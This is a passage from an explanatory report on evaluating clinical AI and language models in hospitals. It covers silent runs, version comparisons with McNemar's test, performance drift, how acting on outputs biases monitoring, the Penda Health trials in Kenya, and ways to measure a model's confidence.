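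Ethics committees waived individual consent for the silent evaluations in the Toronto protocol, the immunotherapy study, and *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which tested a model in New York. They granted all three waivers on the grounds of minimal risk. In Toronto and in the immunotherapy study, the stated reason was that care would not change. The Toronto committee also accepted that the unit lacked the staff to ask every family.

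This reasoning is sound for treatment but weaker for privacy. Many language models run on a vendor's servers, so patients' messages can leave the hospital even when the nurses don't see the score. Gallifant and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through a connection that met US health privacy rules. The kidney model ran on a local computer and sent nothing over the internet. Some families also have doubts about AI in general. Of 44 who answered a questionnaire at the kidney clinic, 68% supported its use in their care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. Even with a waiver, a hospital can tell patients about the run in a notice on the portal.

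A harder problem arises when a hidden output is right and the patient is in danger. Suppose a patient writes at nine in the morning that her calf is swollen and she is short of breath, which can mean a blood clot in the lungs. The assistant scores the message at 85%, but nobody sees the score in the hospital's database, and a busy nurse leaves the message until the next day.

There are good reasons to keep even that score hidden. Before the run ends, nobody knows whether the scores are worth acting on. The kidney model flagged every scan in its first silent run, and acting on those flags would have put infants through painful, unnecessary tests. Acting on outputs also changes care, and the waiver of consent depends on the run leaving care unchanged. But a clinician who learns from any source that a patient is in danger has a duty to act.

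Much of this conflict disappears if reviewers step in based on what they find in the record, regardless of the score. In the invented hospital, reviewers could label each day's messages that afternoon without seeing the scores. A reviewer who finds an urgent, unanswered message records the label, phones the nurse in charge, and logs the call. The reviewer would have the same duty in an ordinary audit without AI. Because the reviewer records the label before calling, the case can stay in the results.

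That rule protects only the patients whose messages a reviewer reads, and a hospital may be able to afford reviewers for only a sample. The hospital could also appoint a clinician outside the care team to read the messages with the highest scores, say those above 80%, and to act if the message itself justifies it. This makes the run a little less silent, so the ethics committee should approve it beforehand, and the final results should include the number of interventions. If there are many, the hospital has found a weakness in its ordinary care and has a reason to end the silent phase early.

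The Toronto evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients while they take part. Because they examine each child in person, they may well notice a danger that the treating team has missed. The four-step workflow includes no instructions for that situation. Any hospital planning a silent run should write such instructions before the run starts, including the name and phone number of someone to contact.

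### A candidate version beside the live model

Before launch, the hospital compares the assistant's results with the pass criteria and with what the nurses achieve unaided. After launch, it compares a candidate version with the live model on the same messages. This can require little extra engineering. The Toronto software, for instance, can send one stream of processed data to several models at once.

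Testing both versions on the same messages makes the comparison much more sensitive, because neither version gets an easier month. Suppose the live model flags 90 of the month's 100 urgent messages. The table shows two possible candidates that each flag 96.

| Urgent messages flagged by | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 90 | 87 |
| Live model only | 0 | 3 |
| Candidate only | 6 | 9 |
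| Neither | 4 | 1 |

Only the messages on which the versions disagree help to show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Candidate A wins all six of its disagreements, and chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 32 times. Candidate B wins nine of its twelve, and chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about once in seven times. This is McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results. If the hospital had instead tested the two versions on different messages, with 100 urgent ones each, it could not have told the candidates apart, because both comparisons would have been 90% against 96%, a gap that chance would produce about once in ten times.

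Candidate B would also miss three urgent messages that the live model catches. A clinician should read those three before anyone approves the switch, because they may have something in common, such as being written in Spanish, that can't be seen from a total of 96.

The comparison has to include false alarms, since a candidate can catch more urgent messages by flagging more of everything. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the same 754 emergency visits in San Diego. One version used only structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The other also had a language model read the notes when the first score was uncertain. Both caught 70.8% of the 139 patients with sepsis, but the PPV was 25.1%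 without the language model and 58.2% with it, which implies roughly 290 and 70 false alarms respectively. The equal totals do not show whether the two versions caught the same patients, which a table like the one above would. The study was not silent, since the deployed system sends alerts to nurses, but the same analysis works on hidden outputs.

Pairing also reduces the number of messages experts must label. If the two versions' flags differ on 80 of 2,000 messages, experts need to judge only those 80 to learn which version catches more urgent messages and which raises more false alarms. They would not learn either version's sensitivity, because both may have missed the same urgent messages.

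A language model may give different outputs for the same message from one run to the next, which can distort the comparison. The hospital should therefore also run a second, hidden copy of the live model to measure this variation. If the two copies differ on 70 messages, a candidate that differs from the live model on 80 has changed little beyond that variation. Nurses also act on the live model's flags, which can distort the comparison by affecting what happens to patients afterwards. Reviewers can avoid much of this problem by judging only the message, without knowing what followed.

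### A kidney model undone by a file format

When a model's performance drops, a team can easily suspect the wrong cause, as happened with the kidney model whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and estimates the probability that a blockage will need surgery. The team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained it on 1,643 scans from 294 patients. The first silent run, from August to December 2020, covered 523 scans from 150 patients. Clinicians had asked for an action threshold with 90% sensitivity, because missing a blocked kidney would be especially harmful. At that threshold, the model flagged all 523 scans, giving it 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

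The team noticed that the new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average instead of 61, and that the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, both statistically significant differences. Adding age and side to the model's inputs barely changed its performance. The team then found that the training images were JPEGs, a compressed format, while the new ones were PNGs. Cropping and adjusting the new images in the same way as the old ones did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them did.

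| Version and data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original model, held-out old scans | 0.90 |
| Original model, first silent run | 0.50 |
| Age and side added | 0.51 |
| Images saved as JPEGs, age and side added | 0.85 |
| Images saved as JPEGs, no age or side | 0.84 |
| Retrained model, second silent run, with age and side | 0.91 |
| Retrained model, second silent run, no age or side | 0.92 |

The file format therefore explains nearly all of the failure, and the change in patients had little effect. Without these experiments, the team could easily have blamed the infants' younger age and spent months collecting scans from more young infants.

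The 0.85 somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the team found the remedy by testing changes on those same scans. The second silent run is better evidence because it used 711 new scans, from 202 patients, after the team had retrained the model on all the earlier data. Sensitivity was 97% and specificity 54%. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed a blocked kidney, so about one flag in five was correct. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a closer look, but not if it leads to an operation.

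The paper also reported a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup tested. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because only six scans of blocked kidneys in the second run came from girls, and a model that detects six out of six could have a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The team also counted repeated scans of the same infant as separate cases, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

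Text can have the same kind of fault. A test set built from old portal messages exported by hand may contain clean text, while the live connection strips out line breaks or garbles accented letters. The assistant would then pass the test but handle real messages poorly, and only a run on the live connection would reveal the problem before launch.

### An immunotherapy system that scored lower on live notes

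Gallifant and colleagues ran the most detailed of these silent evaluations to involve a language model. Their system uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to search clinical notes for six side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart muscle. These drugs help the immune system attack cancer, but in up to 40% of patients they also make it attack healthy organs. For each side effect, the system records how severe it is, whether the clinician attributes it to the drug, and how certain the clinician seems. It does this separately for current and past episodes, which makes 36 labels per note.

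Researchers first tested the system on 263 old notes, then ran it silently at a Boston health system from May to July 2025. Each morning it collected new notes on patients who had received one of the drugs in the past year, and it processed 884 of these notes over the three months.

The paper's abstract gives an F1 of 0.92 for the old notes and 0.72 to 0.79 for the silent run, but these figures measure different things. The 0.92 is for deciding whether a side effect is currently present. The silent-run figures pool severity, attribution and certainty, each reduced to yes or no, and are 0.72 for current episodes and 0.79 for past ones. The first two rows of the table below give figures that are directly comparable.

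| Measure | Old notes | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for attribution | 0.92 current, 0.94 past | 0.77 |
| F1 for certainty | 0.93 current, 0.94 past | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.66, current severity only | 0.52, all three kinds of label |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for every category, so a rare severity grade counts as much as a common one. The two macro figures cover different labels, so comparing them does not measure how much the system declined. Scores for attribution and certainty fell by 13 to 17 points, and detection probably fell at least as far. The pooled F1 for the whole silent run was 0.76. If that is close to the average of the three kinds of label, the score for detection, meaning severity reduced to yes or no, was about 0.7.

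The paper suggests that the fall came from a wider range of patients, new note templates, and differences in how clinicians write. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately. F1 could also have fallen because side effects became less common, without any change in the system's abilities. Suppose a system catches 90% of side effects and falsely reports side effects in 2% of notes that describe none. Its F1 is 0.91 if 20% of notes describe a side effect, but 0.79 if only 5% do.

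The labels may also have differed. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 live notes and agreed closely, but the research assistant labelled the other 782 alone. The paper does not state that they worked without seeing the system's answers, and it refers to "override rates", a term that usually describes people correcting an output they can see. If the reviewers did see the answers, the real decline was probably larger than reported.

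A hospital that found such a fall in F1 could narrow down the cause with fairly little work. Running the current system on the old notes again would show whether the software had changed. Having the reviewer of the live notes relabel a sample of the old ones would show whether the labelling standard had shifted. Reporting sensitivity and the false-positive rate alongside F1 would help to show whether the system had become less accurate or the condition had become rarer.

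### A COVID-19 model when fewer patients deteriorated

During New York's first wave of COVID-19, Shamout and colleagues built a model that used chest X-rays to predict which patients would die, need a breathing tube or go to intensive care within 96 hours. An early version ran silently at an NYU Langone hospital from 22 May to 24 June 2020, and took about two seconds per image on ordinary processors. The wave was receding by then, and 38 of the 375 X-ray examinations (10.1%) preceded a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the older test data.

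The early version's AUROC was 0.717 in the silent run, compared with 0.748 on old data. With only 38 deteriorations in the run, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.80, so the run does not show whether the model had become worse at ranking patients. The final system's AUROC of 0.786 is not a fair comparison because that system also used blood tests and vital signs.

The mix of events had changed along with the rate. Deaths were the largest group in the older data, at 43% of events. In the silent run, 18% of events were deaths and 66% were admissions to intensive care. Admission depends partly on whether a bed is free, so the patients counted as deteriorating may have been less severely ill in June than in April.

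For the silent run, the paper reports measures of ranking but not of calibration, although calibration is what a halved event rate threatens most. A model that kept predicting the earlier rate would have predicted about 76 deteriorations among the 375 examinations, and staff who used its probabilities to plan beds would have reserved twice as many as they needed.

### What staff would do with the outputs

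A silent run cannot show how people would use the outputs, because nobody who treats patients sees them. The invented hospital could learn that its assistant flags 90% of urgent messages and still not know whether nurses will open the flagged ones first or stop reading the others. Some evaluations are only partly silent so that evaluators can learn more.

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes what it calls a silent deployment at Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors in a clinic that prepares patients for surgery made their decisions as usual. They could question the chatbot only after finalising a decision, and they then recorded whether its answer matched the advice of a senior doctor, if they had consulted one. The hospital's research office classed the study as a quality assessment that needed no ethics approval.

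This arrangement suits a chatbot, which responds only when someone types a question. But staff can see the outputs, unlike in the usual silent evaluation, so a doctor who reads a worrying answer can reconsider the decision, and probably should. Staff also choose what to ask, so the results cover only the questions they thought of and miss cases where they saw no need for help.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, used hidden outputs to create a comparison group. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to check a visit while it is in progress and shows the clinician a red, yellow or green alert. When Penda introduced the tool, one group of clinicians saw the alerts, while for the other group the tool logged them without showing them. Penda could therefore compare what clinicians did when they saw an alert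 with what they did when an alert was triggered but hidden, whereas a fully silent run would have provided data only on hidden alerts.

The invented hospital could do something similar on a small scale. Once the assistant has passed its silent run, the hospital could show the scores to four nurses for a month and keep hiding them from the others. It would agree beforehand on which results would make it stop.

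### Few shared rules

Hospitals have little agreed guidance to follow. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. Campanella and colleagues note that the 75 evaluations came from 16 countries and that, as far as they know, only their own tested a model that reads routinely stained pathology slides.

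The studies differed widely in what they called a silent evaluation, why they ran one and what they reported. Few described checking outputs against the clinical truth on site, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they checked. The scarcity of such checks is a serious gap. For instance, a team that compares a model's predictions with billing codes learns whether the two agree, but both can be wrong about the patient. The review also found relatively little about involving staff and patients or about how people would work with the tool.

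The reviewers belong to the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), a larger international consortium that is writing guidance for silent evaluations. In the project's founding commentary, McCradden and colleagues argue that such runs can cover much more than accuracy, including whether a tool works equally well for different groups of local patients. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, February 2026) reported that the guidance was still in development. In the same article, Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, said she would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI. Such a requirement would need a minimum standard for reference labels, since a hospital could otherwise satisfy it by running a model for a month and reporting an AUROC.

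## How the model's advice distorts the outcomes used to judge it

In a silent run, patients get the care they would have had without the model, so their outcomes are a fair test of its predictions. After launch, staff act on the outputs, and a treatment that works can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm.

Suppose the invented hospital also has a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. In one month, 100 patients would deteriorate if nobody saw its outputs. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 40 of those 80 from deteriorating.

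| | Staff never see the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 160 | 40 of 160 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Observed sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Observed PPV | 80/160 = 50% | 40/160 = 25% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but it looks much worse in the column where treatment prevents 40 deteriorations. A more effective treatment would lower its scores further. If treatment prevented deterioration in 60 of the 80 patients, observed sensitivity would be 50% and PPV 13%.

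The hospital can then harm patients by recalibrating the model on these outcomes. Suppose the model gave each of 160 flagged patients a 50% chance of deteriorating, which was correct without treatment. Staff notice that only 25% deteriorated after treatment and lower the model's estimate for such patients to 25%. If the action threshold is 30%, the model stops flagging them, nobody treats them, and 80 deteriorate the next month instead of 40. At the next check, the model's probabilities will look too low, and the hospital will raise them again.

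To avoid this, the hospital has to decide what care the stated probability assumes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, define that probability as the risk under standard care, without extra treatment. Under this definition, a 25% event rate among treated patients does not contradict a stated probability of 50%.

### Labels that treatment can change

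The problem is worst when a model predicts an event that staff can prevent, and much smaller when it detects something already true of the patient. T-MACS, a formula that Manchester hospitals use for patients with chest pain, mostly does the latter. It estimates the chance that the pain comes from a heart attack or a related condition, and patients below 2% can usually go home. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, expected that using the formula would make it less accurate by changing the mix of patients and the link between symptoms and outcomes. But they planned to recalibrate it on about 14,000 visits in which it had guided care, and none of the updating methods they describe adjusts for treatment.

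This is probably a modest flaw for their main outcome, a heart attack within 30 days, because many of those heart attacks will have begun before the patient arrived. It is a bigger problem for their secondary outcome, which includes procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, because a high score could prompt those procedures.

A model's outputs can also determine which patients get a label, which can make the model look better than it is. *AI as an intervention* discusses models that detect structural heart disease from ECGs, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only an ultrasound scan can confirm the disease, and it costs about 20 times as much. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the model flags 80, and all 80 get a scan. Of the 20 it misses, 5 get a scan for another reason. The hospital then knows of 85 cases and calculates a sensitivity of 94% instead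 of the true 80%. The Manchester hospitals reduced this risk by initially requiring two blood tests for heart damage for every patient, whatever the score.

The message assistant's usual reference label is fairly safe from both problems, because it depends only on the message's text. An outcome such as an emergency visit within three days would be a worse choice, because a nurse who phoned the patient promptly could prevent the visit and make a correct flag look like an error.

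### Monitoring the patients nobody treated

One remedy is to check the model only on patients who received standard care, since treatment has not altered their outcomes. Feng and colleagues worked out when this gives valid results.

Suppose staff treat 100 of the 160 flagged patients on the ward and leave 60 untreated. If their choice is unrelated to who would deteriorate, about 30 of the 60 will deteriorate. That is 50%, as the model predicted, so the calibration check works. But sensitivity comes out as 30/50, or 60%, instead of 80%, because the untreated patients who deteriorate are those 30 and the 20 whom the model never flagged. The hospital can therefore use untreated patients to check calibration and PPV, but not sensitivity or AUROC.

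The calibration check assumes conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same score and the same values of any other recorded factors in the analysis, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Clinicians often break this assumption because they can see things that the record does not contain. If they treat the patients who look sickest, perhaps only 18 of the 60 untreated patients will deteriorate, and a correct prediction of 50% will look far too high.

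Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still detect a change if this bias stays constant. Let *r* be the risk without treatment among all patients with a given score, and *u* the risk among those whom staff leave untreated. The bias is the gap *r* − *u*, and if it stays constant, any change in *u* equals the change in *r*. In the example, *r* is 50% and *u* is 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If *u* rises to 45% next winter, *r* must have risen to 65%, and the model now underrates the risk. The hospital has to measure the change in percentage points, because a constant gap in points is not a constant gap in odds. It also needs another source for the starting value of *r*, such as the silent run.

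The gap may not stay constant, however. Clinicians who suspect that a model has got worse may start relying more on their own judgement, which changes who goes untreated. Feng and colleagues simulated this and found that when the model's decline and the clinicians' shift coincided and had opposite effects, the power to detect the decline fell by 30%. They consider such an exact coincidence unlikely.

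When clinicians trust the model too much, shifts in risk can become harder to detect. In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This had little effect on detection when risks shifted for both low-risk and high-risk patients. When the shift was concentrated among high-risk patients, for whom errors are likely to matter most, detection took much longer because hardly any of them remained untreated.

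The researchers also tried the method on real records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was left unchanged, but a version they kept retraining remained well calibrated. A hospital that retrains a model should use different patients for updating and monitoring it, because using the same patients for both can bias the check.

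Weighting is meant to recover the measures that untreated patients alone cannot provide. Each untreated patient also represents similar patients who were treated. In the example where staff choose at random, 60 of 160 flagged patients go untreated, so each counts as 160/60, or 2.67 patients. The 30 deteriorations among them then count as 80, and sensitivity returns to 80/100.

This weighting works only if the hospital knows the chance of treatment for each kind of patient. Feng and colleagues doubt that it can, because nobody can predict how clinicians' trust in a model will develop. Weights also become very large when few patients go untreated. If staff treat 98% of patients who score above 90%, each untreated patient counts as 50 people, and one unexpected recovery can change the month's result. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a related approach that uses past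 records to simulate the effect of acting on a model. This approach also depends on assumptions that may not hold.

Feng and colleagues worked with conventional risk models. Their reasoning applies equally to a language model that outputs an event probability, provided the hospital can identify which patients received the extra treatment. It is much harder to apply to free-text advice, because a paragraph of suggestions may change the diagnosis, a dose and the follow-up date, so patients can't be clearly divided into treated and untreated.

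### Withholding outputs at random

The hospital can remove most of these assumptions by hiding the output for a small, randomly chosen share of patients. Apart from not receiving the advice, those patients differ from the rest only by chance. The hospital should choose among all patients, not just flagged ones, because the absence of a flag can also affect care, for example by reassuring a nurse that a patient can wait.

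If the ward hides the model's outputs for 10% of patients, it hides about 16 flags a month, and about 8 of those patients deteriorate. With only 16 patients, the plausible range for the PPV is 28% to 72%, which is too wide to be much use. After a year, with 192 hidden flags, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. Comparing these patients with those whose flags staff saw also measures the benefit of acting on the model, which in this example reduces the share of flagged patients who deteriorate from 50% to 25%.

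In this example, treatment would have prevented deterioration in half of the 8 patients, so withholding the model's advice causes 4 extra deteriorations a month, or 48 a year, unless staff notice the danger themselves. No ethics committee should accept this harm just to keep a calibration estimate up to date.

Withholding a model's outputs is easiest to defend while there is real doubt about whether they help. The best time to do it is therefore at launch, when the hospital can introduce the tool in stages and randomize who gets it first. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network that hid its tool's alerts from some clinicians, did this in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that the ethics committee required no consent beyond the clinics' usual form, partly because patients received the care they would have had anyway during a phased introduction. That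 argument no longer applies once a tool is part of normal care. A new version can create real doubt again, but only about whether it is better than the live model, so the fair comparison is between the two versions.

A hospital that wants to keep withholding scores after launch could withhold only those near the action threshold. If the threshold is well chosen, the expected benefit and harm of intervening are about equal there, so hiding the score does patients little harm. But the hospital would learn nothing about the highest scores, which monitoring limited to untreated patients also evaluates poorly.

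More serious experiments need stronger safeguards. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) obtained written consent from patients and clinicians for a later trial at Penda, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it.

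### Scoring the advice instead of the outcome

Experts can also judge the output or the care plan directly, which avoids waiting for an outcome that treatment may have changed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. According to the trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2026), a fully trained doctor also saw each patient and was in charge of the care.

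This design compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. It also does not deny anyone a useful suggestion, because the doctor decides on the treatment in every case. Its weakness is that a better plan on paper may not make the patient healthier. Physicians may also prefer the revised plan simply because it is longer or better organised. The Nigerian study also used laboratory tests, whose results do not depend on a physician's opinion of the writing.

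Expert review is a natural way to evaluate the message assistant, and it may be the only practical way to evaluate most free-text outputs. But reviewers need to judge the patient's situation from material the model has not influenced. If they read a clinical note that the clinician rewrote on the model's advice, that advice distorts their review too.

### What Kenyan clinicians did with the advice

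The size of any distortion depends on how often clinicians follow the advice. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda, where most patients see clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics, covering July to September 2024. In each visit, a clinician had pressed a button to request advice from the first version of the AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o.

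| What the reviewers found | Visits |
|---|---|
| The advice led to no change in the clinician's notes | 917 (62%) |
| The advice contained a harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| A harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes, fully or in part | 67 |
| The advice removed or reduced a risk in the first notes | 118 (8.0%) |
| The clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 (25%) |

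By these counts, 58% of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, while clinicians took up 22% to 25% of the helpful ones, depending on which visits are included. The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

That conclusion is probably too strong. A harmful recommendation can appear in the final notes without having influenced the clinician. The researchers audited the cases that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or drug already in the clinician's first notes. A clinician who ignored the tool would still seem to have followed that advice. Helpful advice, by contrast, counted as taken up only if the clinician changed something. The severity ratings were also uneven, with one reviewer responsible for 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up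 found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

The count of 115 harmful outputs is still useful for deciding what to monitor. Reviewers rated 1,455 of the 1,469 outputs as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, including at least 101 of the harmful ones. A hospital that checked only agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful outputs.

In its 2025 rollout, Penda replaced the button with an automatic version and chose at random which clinicians would see the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. This showed that clinicians were often missing or ignoring the alerts, which Penda could not have learned from a count of alerts alone. After Penda made the tool faster and coached the clinicians, the rate fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

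A change of this kind can look like drift. Suppose staff in the ward example treat a random half of the flagged patients at first, then all of them after coaching. Observed PPV falls from 37.5% to 25%, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. A hospital therefore needs to track both its calibration results and how often staff act on the outputs.

Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This is a problem for withholding outputs patient by patient, because a clinician who has learned from earlier alerts will treat the next patient differently even when the alert is hidden. Assigning each clinician to one group, as Penda did, largely avoids this problem.

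108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the alerts. But the physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the reduction may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the alert group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

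### The randomised trial

The later trial tested whether the tool improved patients' health. From April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Expert physicians classified the events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

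Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

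The expert ratings were more favourable than the 14-day outcomes, which showed no proven benefit. Among 2,000 visits that physicians reviewed, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes were each about 70% higher with the tool. A hospital that relied on expert review alone would have called the tool a clear success. Both results can be right, because most primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician writes, so even a real improvement in care may prevent few failures. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

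Uptake was higher in the trial than in the 2024 review, but the two are not directly comparable because the trial covered only red alerts. The experts examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, so clinicians often did not provide the care the experts wanted, even though the advice was usually sound.

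Unlike in the earlier rollout, the researchers switched the tool off in the control group instead of running it without showing clinicians its output. A configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access, affecting 45 visits. Because the tool was off, the trial cannot show how many red alerts the control group would have triggered, or whether the patients who would have triggered them did worse. A hidden run would have addressed both questions at a model cost of about four cents per patient, or roughly $190 for the whole control group.

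## Measuring whether a language model's confidence can be trusted

Once a hospital has reference labels that the model's advice has not distorted, it can compare them with the model's probabilities. Before doing so, it has to know what each probability refers to and how the software produced it.

### Event probability and answer confidence

Tasks that ask what is or will be true of a patient, such as sorting messages by urgency, warning of sepsis or predicting readmission, yield event probabilities. The reference label records whether the event occurred. Other tasks have a correct answer, such as picking a diagnosis from a list, extracting a drug reaction from a note or answering a question about a dose. These yield answer confidence, and the label records whether the model's answer was right.

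Either number determines the other when the question is yes or no, as with the message assistant, but not when there are more than two possible answers. If a model is 60% confident in pneumonia, the remaining 40% covers every other possibility, and the doctor cannot tell how much of it is for a blood clot in the lung.

Some systems output both a risk estimate and their confidence in it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking on the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital who had bled around the brain. The model estimated each patient's risk of a later shortage of blood to the brain, then its confidence in that estimate. About 25% of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong.

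That is less damning than it sounds, because a 30% risk is neither right nor wrong for one patient. Someone has to convert it to a yes or no before it can be marked right or wrong, and even ideal estimates then produce errors. About 30% of the patients in the main analysis developed the complication, so a forecaster who knew only that figure and always said "no" would be wrong about 30% of the time. For a task like this, a hospital can drop the second number and check the first.

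### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, including one that staff reach through a chat window. But models tend to give the same few high numbers for every case. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports an extreme example, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays, so the number could barely help separate right answers from wrong ones.

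Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. If the reply is a single letter or a "yes", the probability of that token can serve as the model's confidence. The hospital needs an interface that returns these probabilities, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that commercial vendors often restrict them.

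Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, and only indirectly whether it is true. For example, a model may split the probability of one diagnosis between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". If a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning may already determine the answer, so the last token can get a probability of nearly 100% even if the reasoning was poor. Training on human feedback can also distort the probabilities.

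A hospital can measure confidence without special access to the model by asking the same question 20 times in separate sessions and counting how often the replies agree. If 14 replies say "urgent", the confidence is 70%. The cost and delay grow with the number of runs, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions to provoke such mistakes. One describes a patient who seems likely to have a brain bleed because of blood thinners, but who has no brain. The four best models, all now old, averaged 48% to 52% correct over 15 runs, against 66% for five physicians. Most of the physicians missed 20 of the questions, and on eight of those, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs. Similarly, GPT-5.5 Thinking's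 estimates in the Turkish study barely changed between runs but ranked patients only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75.

Two medical studies compared these sources. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 US licensing exam questions in 2024. It excluded Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not return token probabilities at the time. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) ran four models 20 times each on 94 multiple-choice cases. The AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

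| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, exam | 0.52 | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-4, exam | 0.61 | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-4o, exam | 0.70 | 0.87 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, exam | 0.58 | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4o, ultrasound | 0.60 | – | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ultrasound | 0.71 | – | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, ultrasound | 0.72 | – | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ultrasound | 0.53 | – | 0.79 |

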